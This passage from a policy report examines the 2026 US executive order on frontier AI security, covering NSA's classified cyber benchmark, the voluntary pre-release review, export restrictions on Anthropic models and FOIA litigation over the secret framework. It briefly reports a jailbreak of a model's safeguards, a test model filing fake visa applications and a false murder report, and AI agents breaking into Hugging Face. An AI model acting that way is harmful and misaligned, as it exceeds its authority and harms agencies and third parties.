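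The senior officials who worked on the order included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. Their draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before public release and assigned the NSA to evaluate them in secret, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.

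Trump called off the signing on May 21, a few hours before the ceremony. He said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had just spoken with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. According to a Politico story that Fortune (2026) summarized, Sacks told Trump that voluntary vetting would in practice be a licensing system and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. An industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead on software flaws, which CISA and NIST usually handle.

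The order Trump signed twelve days later cut the review to at most 30 days. It kept the Treasury's leading role and the NSA's classified evaluations.

### Section 3 from start to finish

The Federal Register published the order's full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2 mostly covers defending government networks. It also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 covers frontier models and gives the agencies 60 days to set up the arrangements.

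They first had to build a classified *benchmarking* process, in which evaluators score different models on a set of tasks. It measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

The next step was to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The order gives no public definition of that term.

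The next sentence is ambiguous because it assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, while the preceding sentence mentions both determining the threshold and designating models. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, reads it to mean that several agencies settle the threshold and the director then decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, thinks the director does both. The difference matters because IAPS's reading gives the Treasury and CISA a real share in setting the standard.

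The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days end when the first outside organizations get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. The May draft counted its 90 days back from public release, so the cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks.

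The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The order gives no criteria for choosing them, only the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get covered models where appropriate. Officials evidently see these models as useful to defenders as well as dangerous.

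Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This clause stops officials from using section 3 to create a licensing system, but not from demanding a license under another law.

| Step | Who leads or decides | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmarking process | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National cyber director, president's science adviser, NIST |
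| Decide which models are covered | NSA director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA director, other Defense Department officials |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | National cyber director, science adviser, NIST |
| Choose trusted partners | Developer and "the Federal Government" | Nobody named |

NIST, and through it CAISI, advises on the design, but neither has a named role in the director's decision. On June 5 Trump issued a related document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI for national security. It directs the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director, acting through the AI Security Center, to work with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI. This work may include joint testing. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a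 Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, does not name CAISI in its account of the memorandum.

### One model goes through the process

Suppose a developer finishes a model in August and plans to give it to 40 banks and utilities on October 1, then sell it to everyone in November.

The developer asks the government whether the model is covered. NSA evaluators give the model a series of secret tasks, such as taking over a simulated bank's network, and it completes most of them. The director consults the other officials and decides that the model exceeds the threshold. The developer learns the result, but the order requires officials to share their assessment only "as appropriate", so the developer may never find out which tasks counted or how close the model came to falling below the threshold.

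From September 1, federal staff can use the model. They use it to check software that hospitals and power companies run, find a serious flaw and report it to the clearinghouse, which arranges a fix before anyone outside the government has the model. Meanwhile, officials review the developer's list of 40 partners, object to one bank and propose a water company instead. There are no criteria that the bank could show it met, and the order creates no right that it could enforce in court.

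The remaining partners get the model on October 1 and the public gets it in November. The developer could have skipped this process, since the order includes no penalty for not taking part. If the model had scored slightly lower, the government would have asked for nothing more under the framework.

### How officials restricted Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

That summer, the government restricted three models before the framework was ready. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable had more safeguards and was on general sale. The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

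Officials acted on a tip from Amazon's chief executive that one of the company's researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic disputed the jailbreak's importance in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details, that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws already on record, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the letter is not public. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

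The letter cited a 2018 law on exports of emerging technology and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. It did not rest on Executive Order 14409. Transformer lists seven officials who, Politico reported, took part in the discussions, including Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. None worked for the NSA. Two weeks later, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", a phrase close to the one in the executive order, but left Fable restricted.

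Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI, without making a legal demand, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before an American model's launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. About 20 partners were to get access at first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the government was approving them "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

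GPT-5.6 became available to the public on July 9, about two weeks after its limited launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CAISI, not the NSA, ran the additional tests. When Axios described the outcome as a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

The official was right that no license requirement bound OpenAI. But less than two weeks before the request, the same administration had forced its rival Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI could not be sure what would happen if it refused. Fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before the letter to Anthropic. OpenAI also considered the limited launch its best route to a wide one. "Voluntary" is therefore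 a fair description of the order, but the government can still apply pressure outside it.

### The argument over the NSA's double role

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, nobody outside the process, including the developer, has the knowledge and access to catch it. For instance, evaluators might give too much weight to a task that older software can already do, and so designate models that add little danger.

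The Federation proposes two changes. First, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's security engineering center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers have secure buildings and qualified staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

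These centers would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, and the Federation counts their existing ties to the agencies that run the benchmarking as an advantage. In Bigo's terms, they are already members of the field. They might well catch a badly designed test but would be less likely to ask whether the agencies are measuring the right danger. Published criteria for partners seem the more useful of the two proposals, because even a rejected bank could read them.

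There are good reasons to leave the decision with the NSA. Its experience with real networks helps it judge whether a model's attack would work outside a test. A public threshold might also help an adversary infer which attacks worry the government most, and a developer could train a model to score just below it. The agencies may also have become more capable. A former federal official told CyberScoop that intelligence staff had once needed "a lot of hand holding" from companies to examine a model, but that the government now felt ready to test one by itself.

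The NSA's double role in setting and applying the threshold would matter less if the standard were public. Many regulators both set and apply standards. The Food and Drug Administration does so for medicines, but it works from published rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. Tech Policy Press, which makes a similar comparison with drug approvals and vehicle safety, criticizes the order for placing such judgments almost entirely inside an intelligence agency. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, says that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold and that the public gets no chance to comment on it.

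The NSA's director may also have a reason to set the threshold low. When the director designates a model, the government can ask for early access to it, and the NSA is one of the agencies most likely to want that access. The voluntary design offers some protection because a developer that thought the NSA was abusing the process could leave, though after June it might hesitate to do so.

### The framework since August

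The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and said talks on the next steps were under way, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. It has not published the text. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that officials had asked companies to review the framework. By September the large developers had done so, but most open-source developers had not. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) considered this unfair to the open-source developers. The order doesn't require the NSA's director to announce designations, so outsiders cannot tell how many models he has designated, if any.

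The policy showed most clearly in September, when Cairncross's office asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. A senior official described this as the policy for every new frontier model, according to a Politico story relayed by the Greek news site Enikos in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In May, Axios' industry source had asked whether the order would prevent companies from sharing models with allies.

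In October the administration also told companies to report incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that a test model submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, 19 of them in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The model had also reported a fictitious murder to the Philadelphia police. The Super Intelligence Force, a new group of senior officials under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, responded that companies had to report such events and repair the damage as a matter of national security. It said it would not tolerate late reports but named no penalty, according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24. As in the Australian waiting-list case, intelligence officials were now handling a safety failure in which nobody had attacked anything.

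A month later the same group softened the demand, recommending that agencies limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months because the threat of punishment might discourage them from reporting. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg story, added that testing under the June order was still voluntary and that Lutnick and Cairncross had discussed it.

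In September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, adding to the oversight provided by the NSA's benchmark. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move away from the June order's government scrutiny. The signatories later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Unlike the NSA's test, the accord also covers biological and chemical threats.

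### Whether a signed order is routine or exception

The order is too public to fit the Paris School's idea of routine. A president signed it, newspapers had covered the quarrel over the draft, and critics could read the text the same week. It also doesn't fit the Copenhagen School's idea of exception. Its opening section mentions "new national security considerations", a much weaker claim than that the country may not survive, and the agencies have to carry it out under existing laws and budgets. It would pass Floyd's looser test, as Kyle's speech in Munich did.

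Bourbeau's combination of critical junctures and routine works better here. The alarm over Mythos Preview was a critical juncture, and the order made the response a standing task by requiring the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark. Earlier routine also made the NSA an obvious candidate for the job, because by June 2026 it had run its AI Security Center for almost three years and was itself using Mythos.

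The growing danger of the models is a strong rival explanation here, because the order came only eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. But it explains the order's speed better than the choice of agency, since CAISI could already test models in classified environments and the administration relied on it for GPT-5.6 a month after the signing. The NSA's knowledge of hacking may explain why it was chosen, but the agency could apply that knowledge without keeping the standard itself secret.

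The letter to Anthropic was much closer to an exception. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, contained no details and led the company to withdraw a product already on sale. Even so, Commerce used an existing type of letter under an existing law. Hoefer argues that such decisions become precedents and can gradually create a rule that nobody has formally adopted.

The June request to OpenAI concerned one model. By September, an official was describing American testing before foreign testing as the policy for all models, apparently without a new order or public announcement. The Paris School expects security practices to spread this way, but the requests came from the White House, not from career staff at the NSA.

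## What classification keeps out of public view

Executive Order 14409 classified the NSA's benchmark for frontier models. Between May and October 2026, the Trump administration also withheld an announcement, a series of test reports, seven pages of procedures and the names of companies that got early access to new models. For most of that time, no official publicly claimed that any of these other items were classified.

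### How officials can withhold a document

Classification is the strictest barrier, because leaking a classified document can be a crime, but most government paperwork does not qualify for it.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of the law's nine exemptions applies. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two. Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) restated. Exemption 3 protects information that another law makes confidential. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information, such as a list of customers, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice.

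Agencies often claim several exemptions at once, so they can lose on one and still withhold the document. The claims may also overlap. In an intelligence case that the Justice Department (2025) summarized, the court found that Exemptions 1 and 3 both depended on whether release would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods.

Companies can also require officials to keep information secret. California Insider quotes a clause of Executive Order 14409 that makes the government's early access to a model subject to "confidentiality" and "nondisclosure requirements". These terms protect a developer's secrets, but they might also stop an official from describing a flaw that customers would want to know about.

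The simplest way for an agency to keep a document out of public view is not to publish it. The agency generally needs no legal ground for leaving a document off its website, and FOIA requires it to justify withholding the document only after someone requests it.

### The deleted announcement and the halted reports

On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with three more developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. By the following Monday, the announcement page was gone. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that visitors saw an error message and that the link later led to CAISI's own site. According to TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*,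 that site had general information about the center but no specifics of the agreements.

In June, a Wall Street Journal story, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order. The deletion concealed little, since copies of the NIST text survive and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) summarizes it. The public mainly lost the government's own confirmation of what it had agreed to.

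More seriously, the same story reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The center kept testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and some were upset that the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

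This looks like the second of the five signs of securitization, secrecy over results that a civilian body would normally publish. Analysts told the newspaper that such sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. But the instruction came from political appointees, and officials described the motive as partly turf. No one said the reports were classified, and CAISI's public mandate was to lead unclassified evaluations.

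CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on May 1, about five weeks before news of the halt. *CAISI Letter* (2026), which Senator Budd's office wrote about the halt, cites the evaluation when discussing how models compared with American ones and the significant security vulnerabilities CAISI had found. A hospital considering a Chinese model could therefore read a comparison by testers with no product to sell. Even if CAISI tests the next version, the hospital will have to rely on the developer's claims or on other evaluators, such as Britain's institute, which still publishes.

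Published reports also let outsiders see what the government chose to test. The two reports from late 2024, for example, left out bias. Without new reports, outsiders cannot check whether the tests have since narrowed or broadened. The halt therefore hides some of the evidence for the third sign, a narrowing of the risks under study.

### A framework that companies could read but not photograph

In August, the White House said its voluntary framework for reviewing models was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the June order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. A White House official acknowledged the difference, telling Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

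Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that the order did not require officials to publish them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. On August 4, officials presented the final version to selected companies but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios found that participants were therefore essentially working from memory a month later. The White House still planned to keep the text private.

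Much of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed. They told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models, which developers do not release for others to run and modify, if those models have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. They also said that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing, cites reports that during the 30-day review the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs every use, and that even the developer's employees would have limited access.

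These accounts may be accurate, but a developer cannot plan a release using only someone else's recollection of a rule. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

### The freedom-of-information case

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, asked four agencies for the framework and for information about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order created. It wanted the text or terms of each program, the companies involved and the legal authority. The group's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asks for a list justifying any refusal, document by document, and an estimate of how much of each document is secret. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited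 resources.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the federal court in Washington to order a response by the end of the month. Its *Complaint* (2026) stressed that the group did not want the classified benchmark or threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, the two sides then agreed in a joint filing of September 15 to narrow the request to four subjects: the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both programs.

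On October 30 the cyber director's office refused to release anything. It reported 30 records totaling 60 pages and said it could not separate out any part for release. Reed (2026), in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*, gives the same figures. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* emphasized that the refusal came despite the September agreement on what to look for, but such an agreement does not normally stop an agency from claiming exemptions.

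| What officials withheld in 2026 | Barrier | Sign that it was classified |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's announcement, from May | Removal from the website | None, and it had been public for days |
| CAISI's model assessments, from June | Instruction to stop publishing | None reported |
| Benchmark and threshold, from June | Classification | Stated in the order or press reports |
| Framework, August to September | Decision not to publish, and no photographs | An official implied that it was unclassified |
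| Framework, October | Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 | Claimed under Exemption 1 |
| Draft order used to show legal authority, October | Exemption 5 | None claimed |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners, October | Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 | Claimed under Exemption 1 |

The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps he was speaking loosely, or only some paragraphs are classified, or somebody classified the document later. American rules allow officials to classify a record after someone requests it, if a senior official takes part. The office wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which falls between the standard wording for Secret and for Top Secret, so the level of classification is also unclear. If officials classified the framework after the request, the White House kept it private first and found the national security justification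 later.

Exemption 3 also seems a poor fit for the framework. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat information that companies share, but officials wrote the framework themselves. The government has a stronger case for withholding the partners' names. Officials said they took the names from confidential customer lists that AI companies had submitted, the kind of information Exemption 4 is meant to protect.

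Exemption 5 may be the government's best defense for withholding the draft order. It covers discussions before a decision, so it fits a draft better than a finished framework. But the government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which courts treat as harder to overcome, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. In a separate case over a legal memo on boat strikes, a judge rejected the government's claims of deliberative process and attorney-client privilege but was still considering the presidential claim.

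The public can still learn something from the list of withheld records. The framework is only seven pages long. The only record offered on legal authority is a draft order dated May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing. The list includes no finished legal opinion. The 28 messages, dated from June 25 to September 17, concern partners cleared for early access to "a covered model". Officials therefore seem to have treated at least one model as covered, though the earliest messages predate the deadline for setting the threshold and may use the term loosely. Nothing on the list is described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

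Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these exemptions in the documents it had reviewed by November 6, and there seems to have been none since. Until a judge rules on them, the exemptions are only claims by the government.

### What secrecy protects

Some of this secrecy is justified. Suppose the NSA tests whether a model can take over a water plant through a flaw that the manufacturer has not fixed. Publishing the task would show attackers the flaw before the plant could protect itself. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's argument that parts of the evaluations have to stay secret and may include classified information.

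Publishing a test can also make it unreliable, because developers train models on text from the internet, and the questions and answers may end up in that text. The next model could then score well by recalling the answers. Evaluators would overestimate its abilities and might restrict a model that is no more dangerous than the last one.

Confidentiality also helps the government get information. Testing is voluntary, and developers would probably be less willing to hand over a model without safeguards, or a list of their customers, if they expected the details to become public. The partners' names are also sensitive because anyone trying to steal access to an unreleased hacking model could use them to target the banks and utilities that have it.

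These arguments apply much less to the framework itself. Disclosing which office developers have to call and how officials choose partners wouldn't give developers material to train a model on or reveal a software flaw to attackers. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, sources also defended the secrecy by saying that the framework will change as the technology develops. But agencies can publish a rule and revise it later.

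### What outsiders lose

Outsiders can find mistakes only in work they can see. Britain's institute disclosed the misconfigured router in its Zero Energy test, so readers could discount the result. If CAISI made a similar error in a test today, its own staff or another agency might catch it, but an academic network specialist could not.

In its complaint, Protect Democracy makes the same point with an incident from July 2026, when AI agents in a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It argues that researchers working on this failure cannot tell whether the federal review tests for it. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident about six weeks later. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published an analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI chose whom to invite, which limits the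 comparison, but the case shows that investigators can publish a detailed account of a cyberattack by AI agents within weeks. According to Axios' sources, the federal framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies that officials did not brief might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. If so, secrecy would work against the order's purpose of getting developers to show their models to the government early.

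People who disagree about regulation have objected to the secrecy for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know its contents (Fortune, 2026). The same article quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who feared that the process would become more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Londoño (2026) objected on behalf of the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" in another Fortune article.

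Legislators also have too little evidence. Protect Democracy supported its request for an injunction with *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (Becker, 2026), a statement by a California state senator whose district includes parts of Silicon Valley. The group pointed out that California's legislature would have to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. Congress, meanwhile, had to decide whether to extend the 2015 information-sharing law, which a senior official said GOLD EAGLE needed.

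Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to rule out. On the plaintiff's page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that an administration that has retaliated against AI companies should not expect the public to trust it to choose who gets early access. The records might show that officials chose the partners sensibly, but a company they rejected currently has no way to find out.

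### Between full secrecy and full disclosure

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by The Daily Signal, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works." The June order would allow this compromise, which is the most obvious one.

Officials could redact any passage in the seven pages that reveals the threshold or a security measure, and release the steps, deadlines and grounds for rejecting a partner. Some of the framework presumably repeats an order published in the Federal Register, so the claim that no part of it can be released is surprising. Officials could also publish the number of partners in each industry without naming them.

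CAISI could similarly resume its reports without publishing every test question. A report might give the model's name, the subjects tested, the scores, some retired sample questions and any known faults in the method. Where a test exposed a flaw in a product, CAISI could wait to publish until the developer had fixed it, as happened with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Readers could see what the government had measured and compare models, though they could not repeat the whole test.

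For material that has to stay secret, the government could bring in outside reviewers with clearances, along the lines of the research centers that the Federation of American Scientists proposed. The reviewers could check whether the tasks resemble real attacks and whether the scoring works. The public would still have to trust them, so they would be more useful if they could publish an unclassified opinion, including any disagreement with the NSA.

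In the FOIA case, the judge can read the withheld pages in private and order the release of any part that is not exempt. But the court can decide only whether the law lets the agencies keep these records secret, not whether the NSA's benchmark measures the right thing.

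## Defense contracts with AI developers in 2024 and 2025

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's public rules banned military use of its models. Eighteen months later, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Money and contracts are the fourth of the five signs that AI has become a security matter through agency routine.

A military purchase alone is weak evidence that AI had become a security matter, because the Defense Department buys almost everything. On the day it announced OpenAI's award, it also announced contracts for aircraft windshields and a wireless network for ships' crews. The AI contracts matter more if they changed how developers handle risk or gave developers a reason to want AI to remain a security matter.

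### OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others and kept weapons as an example, but dropped the general ban on military use. An army clerk who used ChatGPT to draft an order for truck parts would probably have broken the old rule but not the new one.

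OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported it two days later. The company said it had wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such projects.

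Heidy Khlaaf, then at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new wording emphasized compliance with the law over safety, since much of what armies do is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought the wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as the company did not help with weapons development, narrowly defined.

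The deletion is close to what Huysmans called a little security nothing. In the change log of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the entry for that day mentions only clearer and "more service-specific guidance". The DARPA project was already under way when OpenAI explained the new rule, so OpenAI may have changed the policy to fit existing work. But journalists and critics noticed within days, which made the change easier to challenge than a database field usually is.

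### Anthropic, Meta and Anduril

OpenAI's models first reached classified networks through Microsoft, its main investor. Microsoft put GPT-4 on its top-secret government cloud in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft agreed that August to combine OpenAI's models with targeting and data-analysis tools from Palantir, a software company with many military customers.

Anthropic kept its public usage policy but made exceptions in its contracts with selected government agencies. In June 2024, the company's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that these agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The policy's bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons still applied to them. The exceptions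 covered only models at the second level of Anthropic's own risk scale.

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would offer Claude to American defense and intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud service. Palantir would run the model in an environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation, a Pentagon security approval that few companies hold, so Anthropic didn't need an accredited system of its own to enter the classified market. Agencies could use Claude to find patterns in large amounts of data, review documents and support urgent decisions.

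Meta opened its Llama models to defense and national security users the same week. Because anyone can download Llama, this changed what Meta permitted more than what was technically possible. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* described the move as a departure from Meta's own acceptable use policy. Scale AI, a contractor in which Meta had invested (Fortune, 2024), was adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reported that Meta gave similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the rest of the Five Eyes. Meta later extended access to other allies (*Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, 2025).

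A month after Meta's announcement, OpenAI and the defense company Anduril announced in *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024) that they planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's Lattice software to protect troops from drones. Stone and Jain of Reuters reported that the partners would train the models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and would try to detect, assess and respond to attacks in real time. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI's policy had ruled out all military uses.

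No official had declared an emergency to bring these partnerships about, but the companies argued for them publicly, usually by citing competition with China. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) wrote on Meta's behalf of a "global race for AI leadership". Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) also set the Anduril deal in the context of a race, chiefly with China. This was not securitization in the Copenhagen School's strict sense, because the speakers were firms seeking customers, and such firms do not need an audience to approve exceptional powers.

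### How an other transaction agreement works

The Pentagon's direct award to OpenAI in 2025 was an *other transaction agreement*, a contract form for prototypes that is exempt from most federal procurement rules. According to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, Congress created the form in 1989 for DARPA's research and later extended it to the whole Defense Department, and to prototypes and production. A prototype can be a proof of concept or a novel military application of a commercial product, such as a chatbot.

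The department first has to establish that a deal qualifies, in at least one of four ways:

- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Industry and the government share the cost as the law specifies.
- A senior procurement official approves the deal because of exceptional circumstances.

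Large companies can count as "nontraditional" contractors. GAO classifies Microsoft as one in its list of the largest recipients, and the company received $1.7 billion through these agreements between fiscal years 2021 and 2024.

Under an other transaction agreement, the two sides negotiate from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper", and officials choose the terms they think will protect the government. An ordinary contract comes with the standard terms of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Some companies avoid defense work because they dislike those terms, such as the government's claims on intellectual property or the special accounting system they would have to set up. With an other transaction agreement, officials can finish sooner and attract these companies, but they may know less about what the contractor spends.

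The department can pay for large-scale production without holding another competition if the original award was competitive and the prototype meets the criteria written into the agreement. The production deal can be a second other transaction agreement or an ordinary contract. For example, Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, received the shipboard wireless network contract, worth up to $96 million, without competition because the contract followed a prototype project.

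A prototype contract can lead to a production contract worth far more, although production is never certain. The Army gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years for an augmented-reality headset. It later cut the program after technical problems and planned a new competition.

The department enters the amounts it commits into a federal database and reports to Congress every year. These records do not contain the negotiated terms, such as the tests a prototype must pass. GAO also found that the department did not systematically track ordinary production contracts that grew out of prototypes, so it could not tell how often prototypes led to equipment that troops could use.

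Even so, the form has become common. Spending commitments under it rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the defense secretary made the form the default for one of the department's main routes for buying software, and in April President Trump ordered the department to prefer it more widely.

### The OpenAI award

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made the award on June 16, 2025. The Department of War's official notice, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), describes it in one paragraph. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a later copy of the procurement record, shows the award's status after nine months.

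| | Notice of June 2025 | Record as of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value | $200,000,000 | $1,999,999 |
| Money committed | $1,999,998 | About $2.0 million |
| End date | July 2026 | June 15, 2027 |
| Main place of work | Washington area | Las Vegas |

The $200 million is a *ceiling*, the most the government may spend under the agreement. The smaller sum, 1% of the ceiling, is what the government *obligated*, or legally committed to pay, at signing. It had barely changed by the following March. The database may list a lower maximum because it counts only the work ordered so far. A headline that OpenAI had "won $200 million" would have been misleading, because the Pentagon had the option to spend that much but no obligation to do so.

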